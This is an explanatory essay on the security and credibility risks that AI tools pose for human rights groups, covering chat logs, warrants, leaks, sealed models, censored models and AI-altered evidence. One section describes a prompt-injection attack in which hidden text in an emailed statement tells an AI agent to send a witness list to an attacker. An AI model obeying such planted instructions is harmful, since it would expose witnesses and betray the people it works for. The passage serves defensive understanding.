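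The International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* argues that teaching non-profits to use AI won't protect them from attacks that use it. Its signatories include the head of TRIAL International, which pursues war crimes cases, and a technician from the Ukraine War Archive. They want donors and companies to pay for shared services that find weaknesses and warn of attacks, since few groups could afford their own. They expected criminals and hostile states to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That was probably optimistic, since by mid-May Schneier on Security's *Crypto-Gram* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

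Most defenders will therefore benefit indirectly, through repairs to software they already use. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced another $35 million in credits for its models in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A small group can benefit from this work without adopting AI, but it has to install the updates, and an activist whose phone is too old to receive them won't benefit.

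## What using AI exposes

Using AI may do a group more harm than good, even if it adds useful capacity. For a group that holds witness statements, the gravest harm is a leak. Suppose a monitor in Tbilisi pastes a statement into a commercial chatbot to translate it. Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider, but the provider's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider then usually logs the prompt and the answer so that the user can reopen the conversation and the company can check for misuse.

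### Who can read the log

An AI company can read what its users type. OpenAI exposed the Chinese police operation by reading one user's chats, and it can read a dissident's chats too. Its software also scans conversations for signs of danger and flags some of them to human reviewers. If the reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", they report the user to the police, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), which quotes a Washington Post investigation. A request to translate testimony shouldn't lead to a police report, but a statement describing a massacre might well be flagged to a reviewer.

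Governments can demand users' chats from AI companies, and they increasingly do. They asked OpenAI for the content of chats 146 times in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI had received 75 such requests in the previous six months, when it handed over data from 84 accounts, and only 13 in the second half of 2024. Anthropic reported none for the first half of 2025. About 800 million people used ChatGPT in late 2025, so 84 accounts is roughly one in ten million. That is reassuring for an ordinary user, but less so for anyone security services choose to target.

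The first known US federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data came to light in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The investigators didn't know whose account it was, so they asked OpenAI for the account that had produced that text, and OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet of data.

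Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks this warrant was narrow enough. She worries about what she calls a reverse prompt warrant, which would be used to identify everyone who had typed a particular thing. Rights groups have a specific reason to share that worry because they publish their work. If a monitor publishes an AI-translated statement word for word, an official with legal power over the provider could demand to know which account generated it. Rewriting the translation before publishing would make such a search harder.

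American law probably protects the text of a chat fairly well. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications, so the authorities need a warrant from a judge. OpenAI also requires a warrant, and the FBI got one before it obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But xAI's policy mentions subpoenas as well as warrants, and companies can change their policies.

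Officials can often learn who owns an account without going to a judge. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena on its own authority, usually to demand a user's name and contact details. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) describes how the immigration agency ICE has used these subpoenas to investigate people who documented its raids, critics on social media and foreign students who had attended a protest. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that considers these investigations unlawful. ICE sent nearly 500 subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, and has withdrawn some recent ones after users or companies objected. OpenAI also accepts subpoenas for some kinds of data (OpenAI, 2025).

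The Georgian interior ministry has no such power over an American company. It would normally have to ask the American authorities for help, and they could refuse. A Hungarian group has less protection from its own government, because OpenAI serves users in the EU from Ireland, under Irish law, and EU members have quicker ways of getting evidence from one another. A group should ask which governments can compel its provider, and whether its own is among them. An American provider may be the worst choice for someone documenting ICE raids, but for the monitor in Tbilisi it may be safer than a local server.

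Opponents in civil lawsuits can also obtain chats. OpenAI accepts valid requests from parties to these lawsuits and tries to notify the user before disclosing anything (OpenAI, 2026). This matters to any group that a minister or a mining company might sue. In a criminal case reported by Slashdot, a judge let prosecutors use a financial executive's conversation with Claude about possible defences against fraud charges, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and partly because the executive's own lawyers hadn't requested the conversation. The same could happen to an activist facing charges, at least in an American court.

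Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it. For part of 2025, a court order made OpenAI keep chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days of a user deleting them. The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case had sought the data as evidence, over the company's objections. According to OpenAI's list of exceptions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the order didn't cover its enterprise and university customers or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts. Small groups using free or ordinary paid accounts were not exempt. A group that has to use a commercial model for anything sensitive is better protected by a zero data retention agreement than by a promise to delete.

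### Leaks without a warrant

In July 2026 Reddit users found a Google search that listed many other people's conversations with Claude. Some contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the users had pressed "share", which creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. Search engines had found these pages, and nobody had broken in. Many of the links still worked after Google stopped listing them. The same thing had already happened to Grok conversations and to almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

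A monitor could easily make this mistake by sharing a translation with a colleague. Copying the text into an encrypted message instead is an easy way to avoid it.

Apps that relay users' questions to the big AI providers are a less obvious danger. Chat & Ask AI, which claims more than 50 million users, sends their questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and keeps its own copy. A researcher found that a badly configured database let outsiders read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Providers' country restrictions may push activists towards such apps. An Iranian who can't open an Anthropic account may use Claude through an intermediary app, and then two companies hold the conversation instead of one.

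Often, though, the police read the chats on the user's phone. The Washington Post found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the police or an opposing party had found the transcript on the user's own device, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. A lawyer told the Post that most people unlock their phones when officers ask. These cases were in the United States, where people have a right to refuse. Where police beat people who refuse, the chat history on the phone is probably a bigger risk than the provider's log.

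### The Rohingya lists

The best-documented case of aid data reaching a repressive state involved neither AI nor hacking. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya who had fled Myanmar's army. Refugees needed the resulting identity card to get food and health care. Bangladesh then sent refugees' details to Myanmar to ask whom it would take back. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names, along with biometric data such as thumbprints.

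Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that when they registered, nobody had told them their data might go to Myanmar. One noticed afterwards that a printed receipt recorded his consent to a question he had never heard. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and all of them went into hiding in other camps.

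UNHCR disputes this account, saying staff asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice, and gave the same aid to those who refused. Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish what happened to hundreds of thousands of people. But even a refugee who understood the question might have doubted that refusing was safe, as one of the 24 told Human Rights Watch. By 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back, but the lists are still in use. DW reported that in April 2025 Myanmar confirmed 180,000 people on them as eligible to return.

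An aid agency that banned AI could have done the same thing, because the data was shared under a signed agreement between partners. Such agreements and donors' reporting rules deserve at least as much scrutiny as a chatbot's terms of service. The case also shows why a leak can matter years later. The refugees gave their thumbprints to one government in 2018, and a military junta formed since then now decides how to use them.

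### When an email gives the agent orders

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email, nothing guarantees that the model will treat only the user's request as an instruction. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the email, a technique called prompt injection.

A rights monitor is an easy target because it has to accept messages from strangers. Suppose it publishes an address for testimony and lets an AI agent sort what arrives. A security officer sends a document that looks like a statement about a beating, with a line at the bottom in white text on a white page. The line instructs any AI system that reads it to find the list of witnesses and send it to a certain address. A human reader wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it like any other text. Developers train models to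 ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them, but no known method works every time, and the officer can send a hundred versions when only one has to succeed.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. If a chatbot has no tools, the officer can at worst corrupt a summary. To steal the list, the officer needs an agent that reads outsiders' text, can open private files and can send something out. The same abilities make an agent useful. In its essay promoting agents such as OpenClaw, the Human Rights Foundation mentions building financial reports and contacting people on the user's behalf. An agent that handles an activist's inbox also reads text from outsiders.

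The foundation also praises agents for getting to know their users, and notes that a user can store an agent's accumulated "soul" and move it elsewhere. Anyone who copied it would get a record of the activist's contacts, habits and plans that a spy would otherwise need months to assemble.

Even advocates of AI agents have found them immature. The Human Rights Foundation describes its first agents in early 2026 as buggy and concedes that security can be "a big challenge" with open-source tools. That is probably why its toolkit tells activists to keep private files and accounts away from agents. Attackers have meanwhile become more capable. The foundation reported in early 2026 that an AI-driven hacking campaign had targeted Iranians who documented the killing of protesters.

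Switching to a local model would keep the witness list from the provider, but the list would still leave through the agent's own email account. Separating the agent's abilities helps more. One agent could read incoming messages on a machine that holds nothing else, while another, with access to the archive, never sees a message from outside. An agent could also draft replies that only a person can send, though someone who approves 80 drafts a day will eventually stop reading them.

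### Local and sealed models

For plain translation without an agent, a local model removes most of the readers described so far. There is no provider to scan the text, receive a warrant or misconfigure a database, and nobody can press "share" by accident.

The remaining risk is the computer. The software that runs a local model may save every conversation in an ordinary file, so police who seize the laptop unlocked get both the statements and the translations. Spyware on the laptop can also read both. Some programs for running local models also offer online features, such as web search or a larger model in the cloud, and a user may not notice when these are in use. A group can reduce these risks by encrypting the disk, switching off the chat history and disconnecting the laptop from the internet while it translates.

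Groups that can't run a good model themselves can also use one hosted in a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor. The chip sends the user's app a signed statement identifying the software it is running. If the app recognises that software, it encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can open it. The company that owns the server sees scrambled data, and if the software keeps no log, a court order to that company produces very little.

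Gladstein compares this to Signal, whose servers pass along messages that only the phones at each end can decrypt. The comparison is a little generous, because a sealed model has to decrypt a prompt to answer it. The readable text therefore exists on someone else's machine, and its safety depends on how well the chip keeps others out.

Researchers have broken into several generations of such chips. Some measured tiny differences in timing or memory use that revealed what the processor was doing, and others attached hardware to the server's memory. Chip makers repair many of these faults, but they generally don't promise that their chips will withstand someone who can open the machine. A data centre that a country's police can enter is therefore a poor place to run a sealed model that serves that country's dissidents.

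The seal also protects less than users may assume. The app that collects the prompt sees it before encryption, so a dishonest or hacked app can expose the prompt despite the seal. The operator can still see who connects, when, and how much they send, which might be enough to link an activist to the service. Even so, prompts are much harder for a security service to get from a sealed model than from an ordinary provider's logs.

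### Suppliers that switch off or slant

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

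Nearly everyone at a monitoring group in Tbilisi is a foreign national in this sense, and so is an exile in Washington who hasn't become a citizen. A group that used Fable 5 occasionally could switch to a weaker Claude model or another company's, so the interruption was a nuisance. It would have been much worse for a group that had built its daily work around the model and was, say, two weeks from an election. There is little reason to think the episode was a one-off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's new framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only.

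Agents like OpenClaw reduce this kind of dependence because users can switch models without replacing the rest of the system. Open-weight models reduce it further, but several of the strongest are Chinese, and their makers have to follow Chinese censorship rules.

Ryan and colleagues, who also documented AI in China's courts, tested how this affects what the models will say about pictures. Of about 200 images, 160 covered 12 topics likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and protests for Uyghurs. The rest were control images that shouldn't trigger it. The researchers asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

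The results for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, depended heavily on who ran it. Through Alibaba's international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. It also refused some prompts with control images, including photographs of protests unrelated to China. When an American company ran the same model, it answered all the control prompts and 98 per cent of the sensitive ones in English. The rate for sensitive prompts fell to 80 per cent in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese.

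Alibaba's service was evidently filtering prompts and responses, and those filters disappear when someone else hosts the model. The remaining refusals seem to come from the model's training, so a group that downloaded Qwen would probably get them too. The model from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, answered almost everything on an American host.

Refusals at least alert the user. The study also found that the Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when describing Tiananmen, and that Ernie, Zhipu's model and Qwen often described Uyghur protests in terms of terrorism or poverty relief. An analyst using one of them to summarise Uyghur testimony might get a fluent summary that leaves out the main point. The distortion may be smaller in translation, which gives a model less freedom than describing a picture, and the models tested were from 2025. A group could check a model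 in every language the group uses by having it translate 20 statements that people have already translated and comparing the results.

### Compare AI with the method it replaces

The risk of using AI to handle a witness statement is best judged against the method the group would otherwise use, because every method carries some risk. Translators lose laptops, talk to friends and sometimes work for the police, so using AI could either add to the risk or reduce it.

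The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor has 400 statements to translate, each from a different witness. The yearly chance of a breach is 2 per cent with a commercial provider, 0.3 per cent with a local model and 1 per cent with outside translators. Multiplying each figure by 400 gives an average of 8, 1.2 and 4 people exposed per year, so the provider is twice as dangerous as the translators and the local model is the safest.

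The averages do not show how rare and how large a breach would be. The provider would leak nothing in 98 years out of 100 and all 400 statements at once in the other two. Over five years, the chance of at least one such breach is almost 10 per cent with the provider, about 5 per cent with the translators and 1.5 per cent with the local model.

The risk depends heavily on how long the copies exist. If the provider erased everything after a month, and the risk were spread evenly over the year, its 2 per cent risk would shrink to less than 0.2 per cent, which is lower than the risk from a laptop that holds the files all year. The monitor could also divide the statements among four translators. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the average number of people exposed would still be 4, and the chance of at least one leak would rise to nearly 4 per cent, but a single leak would expose only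 100 witnesses. That would help people whose danger grows when the state can piece together a whole network, but not a witness whose one statement is enough to get them arrested.

It also matters who ends up with the data. A criminal who steals a provider's database may want credit card numbers, whereas a translator who leaks may be an informer, and the person who takes the laptop is probably a police officer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the government the witnesses fear gets the data from a tenth of provider breaches, half of translators' leaks and all local breaches.

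| Method | Chance of a breach in a year | People exposed on average | Share of breaches that reach the government | People exposed to the government on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 2% | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Local model | 0.3% | 1.2 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Outside translators | 1% | 4 | 50% | 2 |

On these numbers, the provider is now the safest choice. If the government could serve a warrant on the provider, the share might be a half instead of a tenth. The average would then be 4 people, and the provider would again be the most dangerous choice. This is why an American group documenting immigration raids and a Georgian group documenting police beatings could sensibly make opposite decisions about the same product.

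The figure for the local model is probably too high for most groups. If the original statements are already on the laptop, a police raid would expose them anyway, so translating them there adds very little risk. Likewise, a group that already keeps its statements in Drive should count only the added risk of sharing them with a second company.

The rule is harder to apply when a group has no translators for AI to replace. Many groups can't afford them, so the realistic alternative is to leave the 400 statements unread. That adds no new risk to the witnesses, so a group considering a commercial provider has to weigh an average of 8 people exposed against what a court or a journalist could do with 400 readable statements. A local model would cut that average to 1.2 or less, which makes a capable laptop one of the better things a donor could buy such a group.

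## What AI use does to the credibility of evidence

Rights groups can't arrest or fine anyone, so most of what they achieve depends on courts, journalists and foreign governments trusting their reports. A group that uses AI carelessly can weaken that trust and fail its witnesses, even if none of their statements leak.

### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

In spring 2023 Amnesty International used AI-generated pictures to publicise police abuses during Colombia's 2021 protests. One showed officers dragging a woman away. The pictures appeared on an Instagram account with over a million followers and on national Twitter accounts. According to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*, a small line in the corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

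Amnesty used AI-generated images because it had decided, after consulting partner organisations in Colombia, that photographs of real protesters would expose them to reprisals, according to USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*. Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and the authorities were pursuing some of those who hadn't.

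The Guardian's *Amnesty International criticised for using AI-generated images* (2023) pointed out that a protester in one picture carried a flag with its stripes in the wrong order and that the police wore an outdated uniform. Amnesty replied that it had left imperfections in on purpose so that nobody would mistake the images for photographs. TechSpot reported that Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, called them an insult to colleagues who risk their safety to cover protests. Other critics feared the images would discredit human rights defenders. Amnesty took them down, saying that the argument was distracting people from the victims.

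Nobody seems to have measured whether Amnesty lost trust over the AI-generated pictures, and there is no sign that Colombian officials used them to deny what the police had done. The better objection is that Amnesty gained little by using them. A drawing, or a real photograph with the faces blurred, would have protected the protesters just as well without looking like a fabricated photograph.

According to DW, the Dutch news agency ANP removed a batch of Iran photographs from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. RTL Nieuws had already used three of the altered images, and Der Spiegel had used one. By withdrawing the whole batch, ANP also removed any genuine photographs in it.

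### Calling true evidence fake

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains by calling true evidence fake. The claim becomes more plausible as fakes improve. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines the problem at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is recorded giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. The paper argues that such a claim can help the defence even if it never persuades the judges. Presumably the prosecution would have to spend time and call expert witnesses to prove the recording genuine.

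In 2025, a reporter asked Donald Trump about footage of an object falling from a White House window. Trump called it "probably AI", although his press team had indicated that it was real. He also said he might "just blame AI" if something really bad happened, according to Particle News.

The claim matters more when officials use it to cover up killings. After Tanzania's disputed election in October 2025, CNN verified a video of dozens of bodies on a morgue floor in Dar es Salaam. On social media, the health ministry dismissed the video as fake, but it didn't answer CNN's detailed questions, according to Newstrends' *CNN investigation shows Tanzania police fatally shooting protesters*. The ministry may not have meant that the video was AI-generated, since officials were denying genuine pictures long before AI could generate convincing ones.

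### Five experiments on the liar's dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians keep more support by dismissing real scandals as fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving an American politician. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake, while others saw an apology, a simple denial or no reply. The researchers then compared each group's support for the politician.

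They wrote two kinds of false claim. One suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents, to rally the politician's supporters.

When people read about the scandal, both kinds of claim raised support for the politician across party lines. They did better than silence or an apology. All five experiments used written reports, with 11,820 participants in total.

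Two of the experiments, with 3,467 participants, also used video, and the tactic largely failed with it. The only exception was in one of the two, where a claim blaming opponents helped the politician. The false claims didn't generally reduce trust in the media, and the evidence on whether people stopped believing the scandal was mixed. Some people may have still believed the story but found a reason to forgive the politician.

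A false claim of fakery was "at least as effective" as a simple denial, so part, perhaps most, of the gain in support may come from denying the story in any way. According to a summary of the study, *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

The results are mildly encouraging for groups that film abuses, but many rights groups mainly publish written reports, the format in which false claims worked best. The experiments were also about American politicians, and viewers may find it easier to doubt shaky footage of strangers in a distant city. Video generators have become much better since the experiments, so people may now be more willing to believe that a video is fake. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication that would settle this.

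### When sharpening ruins a real picture

Low-quality footage is harder to believe even when it is genuine. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports experiments in which distorting a real video sharply reduced the credibility of its message, although the content was the same. Each condition used a single video, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other footage. Still, the finding suggests why someone with a blurred picture of an atrocity might want to sharpen it with AI.

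When a generative editing tool sharpens a blurred frame, it fills in the missing detail with whatever its training makes likely, so the result is partly a guess. In January 2026 an AI-sharpened image of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis spread widely. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the sharpened version mistook it for a weapon, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

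An AI-enhanced image gave supporters of the Iranian authorities a way to attack a genuine video from Tehran. The video, filmed from a tall building on 28 December 2025, shows a protester sitting in front of armed security forces on motorcycles, a scene people compared to the "Tank Man" of Tiananmen Square. Someone used an AI tool to improve a low-quality frame, and the tool merged two of the officers into one. After the Israeli government's Persian-language account shared the edited version, the authorities' supporters portrayed the protest as an Israeli conspiracy. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, who described the case in On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, considers this dangerous because jailed protesters face pressure to confess to working for Israel.

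Four months later Trump posted a collage of eight women, quoting an activist who said Iran was about to hang them. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) found that the photographs were real but had visible signs of AI retouching. All eight names belonged to people arrested or missing since the January protests, but only one, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news" in a statement that attacked the claim about executions, so the exaggeration probably did more damage than the retouching. Iran's embassy in South Africa then mocked the affair with its own AI-generated pictures of eight women.

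### Uses that leave the original alone

Using AI to search an archive does the least harm to the credibility of evidence. Mnemonic's partners trained their software on artificial images of a BLU-63 bomb, but every clip it found in the Yemeni archive was real footage that a person could watch. The software may miss clips, and a defence lawyer could argue that Mnemonic looked only for material that supported its case. Mnemonic can answer by publishing its search terms and keeping a record of the clips it rejected.

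When AI transcribes or translates testimony, it creates a new text that can contain errors. For example, a witness might say that soldiers took her brother away, and the model might write that they killed him. At a hypothetical rate of one such error in every 100 statements, a report based on 400 statements would contain about four, and the chance of at least one would be 98 per cent. Even if a reviewer caught nine errors in ten, there would still be a one-in-three chance that an error was published. Human translators make mistakes too. But the witness's own words still exist, so anyone with access to them can find and correct the error.

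Altering a picture is riskier, but the risk depends on the kind of alteration. Blurring a face only removes information. Brightening the whole frame changes every part by a known rule, so someone else can repeat it from the original. Generative sharpening adds details that the camera didn't record, and viewers can't tell which details were added.

An AI-generated scene can illustrate a report, much as Venezuela's AI presenters could read out news that human reporters had gathered. But it can't support any claim about what happened, because there is no original to check it against.

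### What disclosure and originals can repair

Amnesty labelled its AI-generated pictures, but critics still objected. The label was a small line in a corner, easy to miss or crop out, and it only confirmed their complaint that the scene was invented. Disclosure works better when it describes a specific change to something real, such as "we blurred three faces and kept the original".

A bare "AI" label can discredit a genuine photograph. Alimardani notes that ordinary photo software now has AI retouching built in, so a growing number of authentic pictures contain traces of it. A group that forbids AI may unknowingly publish such a picture, and a label that covers both retouching and invention would put it in the same category as the embassy's eight imaginary women.

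The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2020, predates today's image generators, but its advice is still useful. It tells investigators to record where and when they collected an item, compute a hash from its contents and keep an untouched copy separate from their working copy. If a group sends the hash to a lawyer abroad on the day a video arrives, the lawyer can check it against the file years later. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since that day, but it doesn't prove that the video was genuine when it arrived.

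Fact-checkers can expose an altered image quickly when the original is available. The Israeli foreign ministry's Persian account also shared an image of Iranian police spraying two protesters directly with a hose. A BBC Persian journalist had already posted the genuine video from Hamadan, in which the protesters stood before a water cannon without being hit. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) exposed the alteration just by comparing the two.

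Keeping originals can endanger the person who filmed them, because a file may record the place, time and device. In Iran, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recommends apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. It also recommends that cameras and editing software attach a record of a picture's origin by default, and that platforms stop removing it when people upload files.

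Some evidence is weak because the witness was careful. People in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone might have given them away. Such a picture protects the photographer but gives an investigator very little to match against a map.

### What restraint can't prevent

The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari, who works for an Iranian state-affiliated outlet, photographed the aftermath of a strike on Tehran's Niloofar Square on 1 March 2026. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" as proof that the pictures were AI-generated. Experts WITNESS consulted thought the heatmaps themselves looked fabricated. Kouchari published his original files next to the edited ones and predicted that it wouldn't help. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it (anlen and Alimardani, 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*).

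Originals are therefore more useful for convincing a judge or an editor, who will examine them, than for winning over people who already distrust the source. Some distrust of Kouchari was reasonable, given his employer. Fact-checks have the same weakness. Everyone in a survey sees the correction, but online the false accusation usually reaches more people than the correction does.

A group that refuses to use AI can still be accused of publishing AI-generated evidence, because someone else can produce the fake. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, then circulated the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that an investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

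Allies who carelessly share AI-generated material can also damage the credibility of real evidence. An AI-generated image of bodies in a Tehran morgue spread widely in early 2026, and supporters of the Iranian government used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a woman mourning there. The opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners, and the judiciary used the video to dismiss genuine reports about prisons.

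An organisation that avoids publishing invented scenes does deny officials one argument, because they can't truthfully point to earlier fabrications when it releases a real video. They have to rely on an unsupported accusation, which was mostly ineffective against video in the American experiments.

The most convincing reply to a claim that an image is fake is usually a second recording of the same scene. Another photographer captured Niloofar Square from a different position seconds after Kouchari did. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) confirmed the picture of the mourning woman by finding the same wall in two verified videos, then matching a building behind her to a satellite image. A group with thousands of clips could use AI to look for that wall and have a person check each match, without altering the footage.
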